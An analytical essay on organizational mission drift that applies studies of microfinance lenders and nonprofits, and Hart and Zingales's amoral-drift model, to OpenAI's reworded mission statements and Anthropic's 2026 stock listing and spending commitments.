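*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch 2007) compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to borrowers individually, lenders that covered their own costs tended to make smaller loans and to lend more to women, which suggests that a lender can serve poor people without subsidy. But larger lenders tended to make bigger loans and to lend less to women, as did older lenders that lent to borrowers individually. In a 2011 study of 245 lenders, the same three economists found that profit-oriented lenders under regular official supervision kept up their profits but made larger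 loans and lent less to women. Supervision is expensive, and these lenders seem to have recovered the cost by avoiding the clients who were most expensive to serve.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) used ratings reports to study 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years. The industry's average loan size had not risen, and lenders had not moved towards individual loans or city customers. But lenders with higher profit per client tended to make larger loans, as did lenders with higher costs. They concluded that a lender worried about mission drift should focus on becoming more efficient.

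The studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. Mersland and Strøm's average can stay flat while some lenders move toward richer clients, as long as others cut costs and move toward poorer ones. Cull and colleagues' finding about older and larger lenders comes mainly from comparing different lenders at about the same time, so it does not show that any lender changed as it grew. Lenders that started with richer clients may have grown faster. The ratings data have a different bias, because they exclude lenders that never sought a rating, and lenders usually seek one when they want outside money.

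Loan size is also an ambiguous measure. Many lenders start new clients on small loans and offer larger ones after each repayment, so the average can rise because the same poor clients are doing well. Finding out whether a lender has stopped serving the poor requires knowing how poor its new clients are when they first borrow, and few of the lenders in these data sets recorded that.

### Whether nonprofits' missions follow their money

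Two long-running studies of many nonprofits outside microfinance found little link between income and mission. Koch and colleagues followed 155 charities in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Interviewers asked the chief executives for their mission statements in 1980 and about every four years after that until the early 1990s. The researchers recorded which of nine activities and 13 groups of beneficiaries each statement mentioned, and tested whether a charity's sources of income predicted what its statement included four years later.

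The researchers concluded that in this sample, "mission did not follow money." Overall, neither reliance on donations nor the share of income from government predicted a change in a charity's activities or beneficiaries. When the researchers tested individual activities and groups, funding made no significant difference in 15 of 17 cases. A charity's previous mission statement was by far the best predictor of its next one. Every charity that named professionals or people with a chemical dependency as its beneficiaries kept doing so throughout.

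A charity was more likely to add an activity or a group of beneficiaries to its mission if the organizations it shared information, staff or clients with already had it in theirs. Uncertainty about funding made no difference, although the researchers had suspected that it leads charities to copy one another. The researchers could not tell from their data why partners' missions converged. A charity may learn about unmet needs from its partners, or it may hear from them about grants, in which case money would still influence its mission indirectly.

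Berlan studied almost 2,000 annual tax filings from 152 internationally active American nonprofits, covering 1997 to 2010. Each filing includes a short description of the organization's purpose (OpenAI has filed the same form). He and a colleague compared each description with the previous year's and found 266 significant changes in wording, 131 of which altered the range of activities the organization could pursue.

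These figures are among the few available on how often nonprofits change their missions. The wording changed in about 15 percent of the yearly comparisons and the substance in about 7 percent, or fewer than one substantive change per organization over the whole period. Even these rates probably overstate how often missions change, because organizations tend to revise a formal mission statement less often than a few lines on a tax form, and a substantive change could be as modest as adding a second activity. The filings also recorded 431 changes of program and 492 changes of chief executive or board chair, counting each kind at most once per organization per year.

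Many of the edits came in 2008, when the odds of a change in wording were about four and a half times as high as in 1998. The tax authority had just redesigned the form to put the mission in a more prominent place. Berlan concluded that people filling it in had paid more attention to the description, and that some were catching up with changes their organizations had made years before. The financial crisis that began in 2008 seems a less likely cause, because there was no similar increase in 2009 or 2010, when charities were still short of funds, and no jump in changes of program or leader.

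Resource dependence theory found little support in this sample. Government funding, the source that worries scholars most, had no detectable relation to changes of mission. Organizations with more earned and investment income changed their wording slightly less often, as the theory predicts. But so did those that relied heavily on a single type of funding, which should be the most exposed according to the theory. Both relationships were weak and disappeared when each organization was compared only with itself over time. Organizations were more likely to change their mission and leader together after a year in deficit, but with so many factors tested, some will look important by chance.

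Both studies measured official goals, so their findings don't rule out that money redirects organizations. In Berlan's data, organizations with more government funding were more likely to change their programs without changing their stated mission. This is how resource dependence should look in its early stages, when funders influence what an organization does but its description of itself stays the same. Berlan's sample was also poorly suited to detecting government pressure, because government supplied only 9 percent of the organizations' income on average. Donations from the public supplied most of the rest.

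The Minneapolis categories would have missed most of the older cases. A workshop that kept its best workers and turned away the others would still have served people with physical disabilities. A YMCA that replaced prayer meetings with swimming would have stayed in the recreation category if it had listed both activities from the start. Koch and colleagues did check mission statements against what executives said their charities did, and the two generally matched. But the executives chose from a list of broad services such as education and recreation, so a match shows that a charity worked in the field its mission statement named, but reveals little about whom it favored within that field.

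### Rival readings of the same mission

Because the statistics explained so little, Berlan also studied four nonprofits closely, interviewing staff, board members and outsiders and reading internal documents. He distinguishes each person's own understanding of the mission from the dominant understanding, which most people in the organization currently accept. In The Conversation, he reported that many interviewees could not recall the exact wording of their mission statement but had a clear idea of the mission. The dominant understanding changed more often than the statement did.

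Leaders of the American water industry founded Water For People in 1991. For its first decade it built separate water projects around the world, often because a donor or volunteer had suggested them. A new director of international programs thought the organization should commit to particular communities for the long term. The director won over program staff at headquarters and some managers abroad, and together they persuaded senior management and the board. Later the chief executive formed another alliance, which included new board members from outside the water industry, to promote market-based solutions and better monitoring. When Berlan did his research, staff still disagreed about whether this was central to the mission.

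He found similar coalitions in the other three organizations. They usually started with three to ten people who shared a view of the mission and were dissatisfied with how things stood. A few had formal authority, and the rest were mostly middle-level staff whom colleagues respected. They gathered evidence and allies until they had just enough support to act, often by working around powerful opponents. Afterwards some opponents left, and others gradually accepted the new understanding.

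Money was a factor in all four cases, but it seldom started the change. ActionAid, an international development charity, received about 70 percent of its income from people who sponsored individual children. A small group inside the charity wanted it to move from running development projects to helping poor people claim their rights, which is harder to show to sponsors. ActionAid made the change and then had to persuade its sponsors to stay. It also sought other funders, and the sponsors' share of income fell to half. ActionAid thus chose its work first and then adjusted its funding to fit, which reverses the order in resource dependence theory, where funders' preferences come first.

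The Marshall Legacy Institute, which works on clearing landmines, won larger government grants on three occasions, each for work it was already doing. Three major donors to the Institute and Water For People told Berlan that the nonprofits had approached them, and that they funded the work because it already matched their priorities.

That evidence fits his account, but it also shows how funders can influence charities without asking any of them to change. If funders support only the charities whose plans they like, those charities grow and the others stay small. This could redirect a whole field even if every director in it truthfully reported that no donor had interfered. Money may also affect which side wins a disagreement within an organization. ProLiteracy, an adult literacy organization, was formed by a merger that its two predecessors had twice discussed and abandoned. The third round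 of talks succeeded partly because both had run into financial difficulty, which helped supporters of the merger overcome their colleagues' doubts.

Berlan acknowledges that people tend to credit themselves and their organizations with more control over events than they had. He also calls the coalition model a theory for later researchers to test. *Are we on the same page?*, a later article by Berlan, Lim and Campos, examines how people inside human service nonprofits come to share an understanding of the mission.

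### Why famous cases say little about frequency

The workshops, the YMCA, the Townsend movement and the March of Dimes are well known because their missions changed. Sociologists have written few articles about charities that kept their founding missions for decades with the usual worries about money, because such articles would be dull. Berlan also chose one of his cases, Water For People, because it had changed so much, although another, the Marshall Legacy Institute, changed relatively little.

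Choosing cases by their outcome makes it impossible to say how common the outcome is, and can also make a condition that had no effect look like a cause. Suppose that 100 charities depend on a single funder, another 100 have secure endowments, and ten in each group replace their missions. Dependence made no difference, but a researcher who studies only the ten dependent charities that changed will find a powerful funder in every one, and can probably tell a convincing story about how each mission changed to suit the funder. To discover the mistake, the researcher would also have to study the endowed charities and the dependent ones that kept their missions.

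Case studies are still the best evidence of how a mission changes. The margin note that Scott found connects a particular belief to a particular benefactor more convincingly than any regression could. But such cases cannot show how likely an organization under similar pressure is to change in the same way. The same limit applies to cases of AI companies under pressure from investors, and these companies attract the most attention when they break a promise.

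Studies with large samples also have gaps. Koch and colleagues began with 229 charities, and about a third had dropped out by the end of the study. They point out that missions may have looked stable partly because charities that stick to their missions are more likely to survive. The dropouts could also have made missions look less stable, because a sample of survivors would eventually lose an organization like the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which kept its principles and declined. The interviews were four years apart, so the study could also have missed a charity that moved into a new field for a grant and came back when the money ran out.

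## Why building advanced AI puts pressure on the mission

The charities in the previous section mostly needed money to keep running year to year. A company that trains advanced AI models must commit money much further ahead, because it orders chips and data centers before it knows what the resulting model will earn. Investors will take that risk for a share of the profits. Once they invest, many of the people the company relies on gain when it puts profit before its mission.

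### OpenAI's case for taking investors

Donations funded OpenAI at first. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), its founders made it a nonprofit partly so that no duty to maximize profit would constrain them. They later concluded that they could not develop AI competitively without far more capital. In 2019 OpenAI set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit, sold stakes in them to investors and gave stakes to employees. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they had put in.

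OpenAI made the argument again in December 2024, when it announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. This time it argued that neither donations nor investors with capped profits would cover the enormous cost of developing AGI. It has since removed the cap.

OpenAI's reasoning is the same both times. Its mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, and to do that it must build AGI. Building AGI costs more than donors will give, and investors will supply the rest only on terms that attract them. By this reasoning, accepting those terms serves the mission.

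This resembles the reasoning of Michels's party leaders, who gave up parts of their program to preserve the organization that was supposed to carry it out. It also has no obvious stopping point. If the cost of AGI justifies a capped return, a higher cost can justify an uncapped one, and the argument contains no exception for commitments that are too important to give up. To set a limit, OpenAI would have to name a commitment that it would keep even if that meant it had to stop building AGI.

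Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the need for money shaped OpenAI more than any design did. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he called OpenAI's for-profit arm "the best that could have been done, given the constraints," and said nobody had ever judged it ideal.

### What the companies have raised and promised to spend

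On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list its shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The widely reported $81 billion leaves out shares that the banks handling the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

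Anthropic published its finances on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then and still had $131 billion of it. The share sales bring the total raised to about $259 billion.

Anthropic has so far used up little of this money. In the first half of 2026, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) reported losses of more than $80 billion for the year, but Mowshowitz traces that figure to an accounting rule. Investors held notes that would convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record a loss on the notes, although no cash left the company.

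The large bills are still to come. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gave a lower figure a month earlier, perhaps because it counted different things or because Anthropic signed more contracts in between. PYMNTS also reports that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and reached $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. Even at that quarter's rate, $800 billion is more than 17 years of revenue. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of the share sales would together cover less than a third of the $800 billion.

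Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, writes that AI companies need more investment because their revenue, though massive, is not keeping pace with their spending. This describes Anthropic's planned spending better than its spending so far. But a commitment to buy computing power can constrain a company more than money it has already spent. If Anthropic held back a model for a year because it seemed unsafe, it would presumably still owe its suppliers, and it would have less income to pay them.

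OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its own filing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided when to list, and Anthropic reached the market first. OpenAI's draft went to the regulator and not to the public, so outsiders could not use it to compare the two companies' accounts. Investors had valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024, and Microsoft alone had invested about $13 billion by then.

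Preparing to go public can also put pressure on a company's commitments. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to get a good price for its shares, he would not be surprised to see the company ask state attorneys general to modify the terms of its 2025 restructuring.

### Whether the organization has to build AGI itself

These sums support OpenAI's claim that a charity could not pay for AGI. Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged money to charity that, together with a new company fund and matching gifts, could total $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If all of it went to computing power instead, it would cover less than a fifth of Anthropic's commitments. The pledges are also worth that much only because investors value the company so highly.

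The argument also assumes that an organization that wants AGI to benefit humanity must build AGI itself. OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate did not require this. It gave the nonprofit's purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology, which the nonprofit could have done by making grants. A charity with a modest budget can pay for safety research, test other companies' models or advise governments. The National Foundation helped to end epidemic polio by funding Salk's vaccine research, without manufacturing vaccines itself. If building AGI is only one means of benefiting humanity, then an organization that gives up other commitments to keep building may be treating that means as its mission.

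There are good replies to this. Salk wanted to prevent polio as much as the Foundation did, but a charity that wanted safer AI would have to persuade companies with a lot of money at stake. Some safety research requires access to the most advanced models, and their owners can refuse it. The people who build AGI will also make decisions about it that outsiders can only criticize.

These replies depend on whether the influence a company gains by building the most advanced models outweighs what it gives up to pay for them. OpenAI's founders thought they needed more capital to develop the technology competitively, and the cost of keeping up depends partly on what rivals spend. When one company raises a record sum, the others can argue more persuasively that they need more capital too.

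### How well-meaning shareholders can sell to a harmful bidder

Investors' money can endanger a mission even if the investors are not greedy. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) begin with shareholders who care about more than money. Many people pay extra for electric cars or fair-trade coffee, so Hart and Zingales ask why these people would want the companies they own to ignore the harm those companies cause. Milton Friedman's answer was that companies should make money and let individuals do good with it.

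Hart and Zingales think companies can leave charitable giving to their shareholders, who can donate their dividends as easily as the company can. But this doesn't work when damage is hard to undo. A Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings might achieve more by stopping the company from selling high-capacity magazines than by giving the profits to a gun control campaign.

In their model, a founder sells all her shares to the public, and a new board chooses between a clean policy and a dirty one. One of the paper's examples has a clean policy that earns $100 and a dirty policy that earns $150 but does $60 of damage to other people. A shareholder votes for the clean policy if

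weight given to the damage > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage.

Here the right-hand side is 50 ÷ 60, or five-sixths. Someone who cares about other people's losses almost as much as their own would vote for the clean policy.

Suppose that a bidder who cares only about money offers shareholders $120 for the clean company. The bidder will buy any shares offered, and announces that anyone who doesn't sell now will have to sell later at a price that values the company at $110. (The paper gives the rule for these two prices, and the figures here are illustrative.) Shareholders should sell whether they expect the bid to fail or succeed. If it fails, they can buy the shares back at the old price of $100, and if it succeeds, they get $120 instead of $110. The bid therefore succeeds even if most shareholders would have voted against it, and the bidder makes $30 by switching to the dirty policy.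 A board that expects such a bid may switch first to keep its job. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift.

Nobody has the same reason to make the opposite bid, because the buyer would have to pay $150 for a dirty company and would then own a clean one worth $100. This assumes the buyer gets no satisfaction from preventing the damage. Hart and Zingales recognize that readers may question this assumption, and some philanthropists would presumably pay $50 for that satisfaction.

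A simplified case, which is not in the paper, shows why the number of shareholders matters. A shareholder gains $1 by selling to a bidder who will cause $1,000 of harm. The shareholder gives other people's welfare a weight of 0.01 and has probability *p* of deciding whether the bid succeeds. The felt cost of selling is

$1,000 × 0.01 × *p* = $10*p*.

The shareholder refuses to sell if *p* is above 0.1. In a company with ten equally important shareholders, each might hesitate. In a company with thousands, *p* might be 0.001, so the felt cost is one cent and the shareholder sells. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their vote will decide the result, so the same person would vote against the bid in a ballot, where *p* is 1 and the felt cost is $10.

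In the simplified case, small shareholders feel more responsible for a company's damage than they do in Hart and Zingales's paper. Hart and Zingales assume that someone who owns a thousandth of a company feels responsible for only a thousandth of its damage, even with the deciding vote. Applying that assumption to the simplified case would reduce shareholders' sense of responsibility much further. In both versions, though, people feel less responsible when their own decision is less likely to matter.

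Hart and Zingales write that unrestricted takeovers of this kind no longer happen in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware have made it very hard for a bidder to pay holdouts much less than other shareholders, and a common takeover defense, the "poison pill", effectively requires a bidder to win a shareholder vote. They think amoral drift may persist mainly because directors wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value. Martin Shkreli, for example, cited such a duty when his company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold.

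Their paper considers several ways for a founder to protect a clean policy, such as shares with extra votes or a board that picks its own successors. The one they advocate is letting shareholders vote on company policy. The Harvard Law Review's chapter leaves out the shareholder vote and describes all the options as taking power away from shareholders. This omission matters because the shareholders in the takeover example have decent preferences but no good way to act on them. But a vote would help only if enough of them cared. Under the formula, shareholders would vote against a dangerous product that promises enormous profits only if they gave the damage a correspondingly large weight.

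### Employees and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary investors but gave large stakes to employees and technology suppliers. The chapter calls them superstakeholders because they have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also halt the company by withdrawing their work or computers.

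AI companies had little choice but to pay for scarce skills and services partly in shares, because start-ups are short of cash and banks rarely lend to them. Shares give employees more reason to want their company to take risks. Someone on a plain salary usually prefers a stable employer, because they could lose their job if a risk fails and may earn little more if it succeeds. Employees with shares profit when a risk succeeds, and an AI engineer whose company fails can easily find another job. OpenAI's share price nearly tripled in the year before its employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in February 2024.

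Microsoft was in a similar position as a supplier. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. When the nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned as CEO within days.

This is good evidence that employees and a supplier can together overpower a board that answers to no shareholders, but weaker evidence that they did so for the money. A lot of money was at stake, since outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company at zero. But employees who trusted Altman, or who resented the board's surprise decision, would have made the same threat. The chapter's account of what happened is admittedly speculative.

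Superstakeholders might also care about the mission. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80 percent of their shares, and the donated shares would be worth $112 billion at the offering price. They would still keep about $4 billion each on average, so the pledge probably makes little difference to how they live. It weakens the suspicion that they want profit for themselves. But a person who intends to give a fortune away still has a reason to increase it, and can feel better about doing so than someone who wants to spend it on themselves.

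The chapter considers reducing the pressure by making part of employees' pay depend on safety, so that they receive fewer shares if the company's systems cause accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, though, and research on similar bonuses for executives suggests that boards set social targets that are nearly always met. Performance shares also usually pay out after about three years, while some of the harm from today's research might appear much later.

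The other idea is to borrow money and pay employees and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have designed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. In both cases, abandoning the mission would cost the shareholders money. But lenders who will accept a poor return to support somebody else's mission are hard to find, as donors were.

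### What changes when a company lists its shares

The chapter appeared in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. Hart and Zingales had described a company whose founder sells it to the public. Anthropic now falls somewhere between a private company and the kind they described.

| Assumption in the takeover model | Private AI company | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Many small shareholders, each unlikely to decide anything | Mostly false, because founders, staff, suppliers and large funds own most of it | True of the shares on public sale |
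| A bidder can buy control from them | False, because there is no open market in the shares | Still false while the founders keep control |
| A share price shows what restraint costs | Only at funding rounds and staff share sales | Every trading day |
| The company needs no more money from investors | False | Probably false |

A hostile takeover remains unlikely. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz thinks the founders' class will let them largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. OpenAI's structure also made it hard to buy while it was private. In February 2025, Altman promptly rejected a $97.4 billion offer from a group led by Elon Musk.

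Hart and Zingales's model leaves out the pressure that probably matters most to AI companies, which is the need to keep raising money. The company in their example already has its technology and never goes back to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to do so repeatedly, and investors who are unhappy with the mission can decline to put in more. This is resource dependence rather than takeover pressure, and shares with extra votes don't protect against it, because founders who can outvote every public shareholder still can't make anyone buy new shares.

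The listing may also change how superstakeholders behave. An employee who can sell shares on any trading day has less to lose from one bad week than one who must wait for the company to arrange a sale. But staff can now see within minutes how much a cautious decision has cost them. Anthropic's employees also have formal power. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trustees appointed to look after the company's mission.

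The seven suppliers that bought shares privately are superstakeholders in the chapter's sense, but they bought less than 2 percent of the company, so their influence comes mainly from what they sell. Anthropic buys from several of them, so it may depend less on any one supplier than OpenAI once did on Microsoft. This protects Anthropic only when the suppliers disagree, and it does not help if they all want Anthropic to buy more chips.

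Listing on a stock exchange could help the mission in one way. It would let a company raise money from the ordinary, fairly conscientious people in Hart and Zingales's model, which the chapter points out private start-ups cannot do. The company could sell bonds tied to safety goals to the public, or let small shareholders vote on safety policy, although the vote would be only advisory as long as the founders held control.

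### When a rival takes the business

A company that resists all this pressure may still achieve little if a less careful competitor takes its customers. But Hart and Zingales show that competition can also make good behavior cheaper. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at $6 each with a dirty process or at $8 each with a clean one, and the dirty process does $400 of damage. At a selling price of $10, choosing the clean process costs the owners $200 in lost profit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the dirty process earns only $100 and the clean one loses money. The owners can then avoid the damage by closing the factory, which costs them only the $100 profit.

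The result is less comforting than it sounds, because the company would not survive the clean choice. Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers may value the company's survival for its own sake, which could persuade shareholders to accept the dirty process. For an AI company, the clean choice would be to stop building the most advanced models, and its staff and suppliers have more to lose from that than most shareholders do.

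Hart and Zingales also consider two companies that sell the same product, one of which has already chosen the dirty process. If the other chooses the clean process, it may lose the whole market, and its rival may then do more damage than the two would have done together. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things "if others would do them anyway in your absence", and leave the question open.

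Whether turning down harmful work reduces harm depends partly on how much harm a rival would cause by doing it instead. If an AI company turns down work that would have caused $100 of harm, and a rival does it and causes $80, the refusal prevented $20 of harm. If the rival is careless and causes $150, the refusal added $50 of harm. An AI company can therefore defend almost any product by assuming a sufficiently careless rival. But that assumption is about particular competitors, so outsiders can ask for evidence.

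Anthropic's filing relies heavily on competition. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but that its other proposals for slowing AI development must apply to the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic did accept a small delay alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

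Supporters of such companies can reply that a safety-minded leader sets standards for everyone else. If the leading company tests its models thoroughly and still makes money, rivals can no longer say they cannot afford to do the same. Customers can ask other companies for the same testing, and legislators can require a practice that already exists. A small laboratory that took the same precautions would prove much less, because people could say it had nothing to lose.

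For this to work, the leader has to accept burdensome precautions, since rivals would probably have adopted the easy ones anyway. It also has to stay in the lead, which requires the same capital and speed that put pressure on the mission. And every company can make this argument about itself. If four laboratories each race because they believe they would be the most responsible winner, at least three of them are wrong, and together they have made the race faster. OpenAI may have set some standards, but its release of ChatGPT in 2022 also set off much of the present competition.

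A company that believes it is setting standards could say in advance which costly practice it expects its rivals to copy, and by when. If no rival had copied it by then, the company would need another justification for building AGI. A law that required the same precaution of every competitor would not depend on rivals choosing to copy the company, and customers in the countries it covered could not avoid the cost by switching to a less careful company.

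## How OpenAI's mission was reworded

American charities must briefly describe their mission in a public tax return, Form 990, each year. OpenAI's nonprofit filed nine of these returns, for 2016 to 2024, and changed the wording of its mission five times. The returns cover the years before and after OpenAI began to take investors' money in 2019.

OpenAI signed its return for 2018 in November 2019 and its return for 2024 in November 2025. The mission statement in each return is therefore the wording OpenAI chose almost a year after the period the return covers.

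### What each document contained

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's attorney general, includes the certificate that created it in December 2015. The nonprofit was to fund AI research and "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing software so that anyone can use and modify it. The certificate described the nonprofit as "not organized for the private gain of any person" and did not mention safety or AGI.

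*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) gives the mission wording from all nine of OpenAI's tax returns. The first, from 2016, was more specific. OpenAI's goal was to develop digital intelligence in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It wanted to help the world build safe AI, to see the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and to share its plans and capabilities openly.

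| Returns for | Main aim | Openness | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole | Yes | Yes | Help the world build safe AI |
| 2018 and 2019 | The same | No | Yes | The same |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | No | Yes | The same |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | No | Yes | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI |
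| 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity | No | Yes | The same, plus "safely" in the main aim |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No | No | None |

Some press accounts got this history wrong. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, seems to have counted the six versions rather than the five changes between them. Gioino also reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but it was only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The word "safe" was in all eight returns before 2024, so the 2024 return removed a commitment to safety that OpenAI had made from the beginning, as well as the more recent "safely".

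OpenAI removed openness from its mission statement first, in its tax return for 2018. In the same return, which Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* transcribes, OpenAI reported no material changes to its governing documents, so its certificate of incorporation still committed it to open source "when applicable". In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI had said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. But by the time it signed the return, it also had a for-profit arm that needed something to sell. Both explanations fit the timing, and both may be true.

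The phrase about financial return lasted much longer, and by the end it no longer described how OpenAI paid for its work. The nonprofit received $49.9 million in contributions in 2018. By 2022 investors were financing the for-profit arm, so OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year shows contributions of $1,611. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. The return for 2023, which OpenAI signed on November 13, 2024, still included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

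OpenAI could defend the phrase by pointing out that its subsidiaries' governing documents had to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, so nobody was legally obliged to maximize returns. But an organization that will owe billions of dollars unless it restructures to suit investors is constrained by their need for a return, whatever its documents require. The official goal had stayed the same while the operative goal changed, as Perrow's distinction would suggest.

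OpenAI also changed how it described its related companies in its return, a year before it changed the mission statement. In the 2022 return, it described them as legally bound to follow "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the 2023 return, it wrote only that they were legally bound to pursue the mission.

### Whether the 2024 return only caught up

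The 2024 wording may have an innocent explanation. Berlan found that some charities used the tax form to catch up with changes they had made years earlier, and OpenAI may have done the same. More than seven years before the return was filed, its Charter gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate to make this its legal purpose, and kept the sentence about private gain. The only change to its governing documents that OpenAI reported in the return was the nonprofit's new name, the OpenAI Foundation.

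The new wording came from the certificate, but that does not explain why OpenAI waited so long to use it. OpenAI signed its returns for 2020 to 2023 after the amendment, and all four still had the longer mission. OpenAI edited that mission in three of them. One edit added "safely" in the 2022 return, more than two and a half years after the amendment. Evidently, the longer text was not just being copied forward each year by an accountant who didn't read it.

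OpenAI also seems to have tolerated differences between versions of its mission. In the mission line of its tax return for 2020, OpenAI wrote about advancing digital intelligence, but a page later it described its mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". The two aims differ, and neither matches the certificate exactly.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, and signed the tax return with the short mission 20 days later. The most likely explanation for the new wording is that OpenAI wanted its documents to agree. Opponents of the original plan had relied on the nonprofit's certificate, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the restructuring would go beyond what that certificate allowed. Under the final plan, according to Not For Private Gain, the new company's certificate adopts the nonprofit's mission as its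 public benefit, so a different mission in the tax return would have been awkward.

If so, deleting "safely" probably had little or no legal effect, because a nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate. Willison notes that the mission on a tax return has some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. The return was also the only one of these official descriptions that made safety a condition of the mission itself. OpenAI could have made the documents consistent by adding the word to the certificates instead.

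### Four kinds of edit

The simplest way to reword a mission is to delete a constraint. OpenAI removed openness in 2018, and in 2024 it removed safety and the phrase about financial return. It also removed the goal of spreading the benefits of AI as widely and evenly as possible, which received much less attention. The words "all of humanity" cover some of this, but they don't require an even distribution. If AGI gave a few thousand shareholders a trillion dollars and everyone else slightly cheaper medicine, it would benefit all of humanity, but very unevenly.

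Another kind of edit makes the aim more abstract. Until 2024 OpenAI's mission was to build something, and outsiders could see whether it had. Its mission is now to "ensure" that AGI benefits humanity, which also depends on governments, customers and other AI companies. Read literally, this is more demanding, because OpenAI would fail if a rival's AGI did great harm, even if its own did none. (In its Charter, OpenAI accordingly promises to assist a rival in some circumstances.) But no single company can ensure this, and the mission has no date by which anyone could say that OpenAI had failed.

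OpenAI also changed the key term in its mission, from "digital intelligence" in its early tax returns to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and then to AGI. The first term could include a chess program, but the second requires broader abilities, and AGI is usually a higher standard still. A charity could have done useful work to advance digital intelligence with a few million dollars, but each change directed the mission towards more powerful and more expensive systems.

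The last kind of edit swaps aims and means. In 2016 OpenAI wanted the world to have safe AI and offered to help build it. In the 2021 tax return, building and deploying AI became the mission itself, which resembles goal displacement. The 2024 wording partly reversed this by removing building from the mission. OpenAI now treats building as its method, and safety has also moved from the mission to the method. Gioino quotes its plan to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". An organization can change its methods without changing its mission, so a commitment to safety is easier to drop when it is part of the method than when it is part of the mission.

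OpenAI dropped one commitment early, added some wording about safety while it was growing, and then removed nearly everything specific when it restructured. In its return for 2021, it promised to deploy AI "responsibly", and in its return for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, it added "safely". These additions are hard to explain if financial pressure steadily weakened the mission, because OpenAI already depended heavily on Microsoft's money by then.

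### What counts as AGI

The meaning of OpenAI's mission to make AGI beneficial depends on how AGI is defined, and OpenAI has used more than one definition. The Charter, as EncycloReader quotes it, defines AGI by ability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is still vague because it leaves unclear whether the work includes physical jobs, and whether a system must outperform the average worker or the best one.

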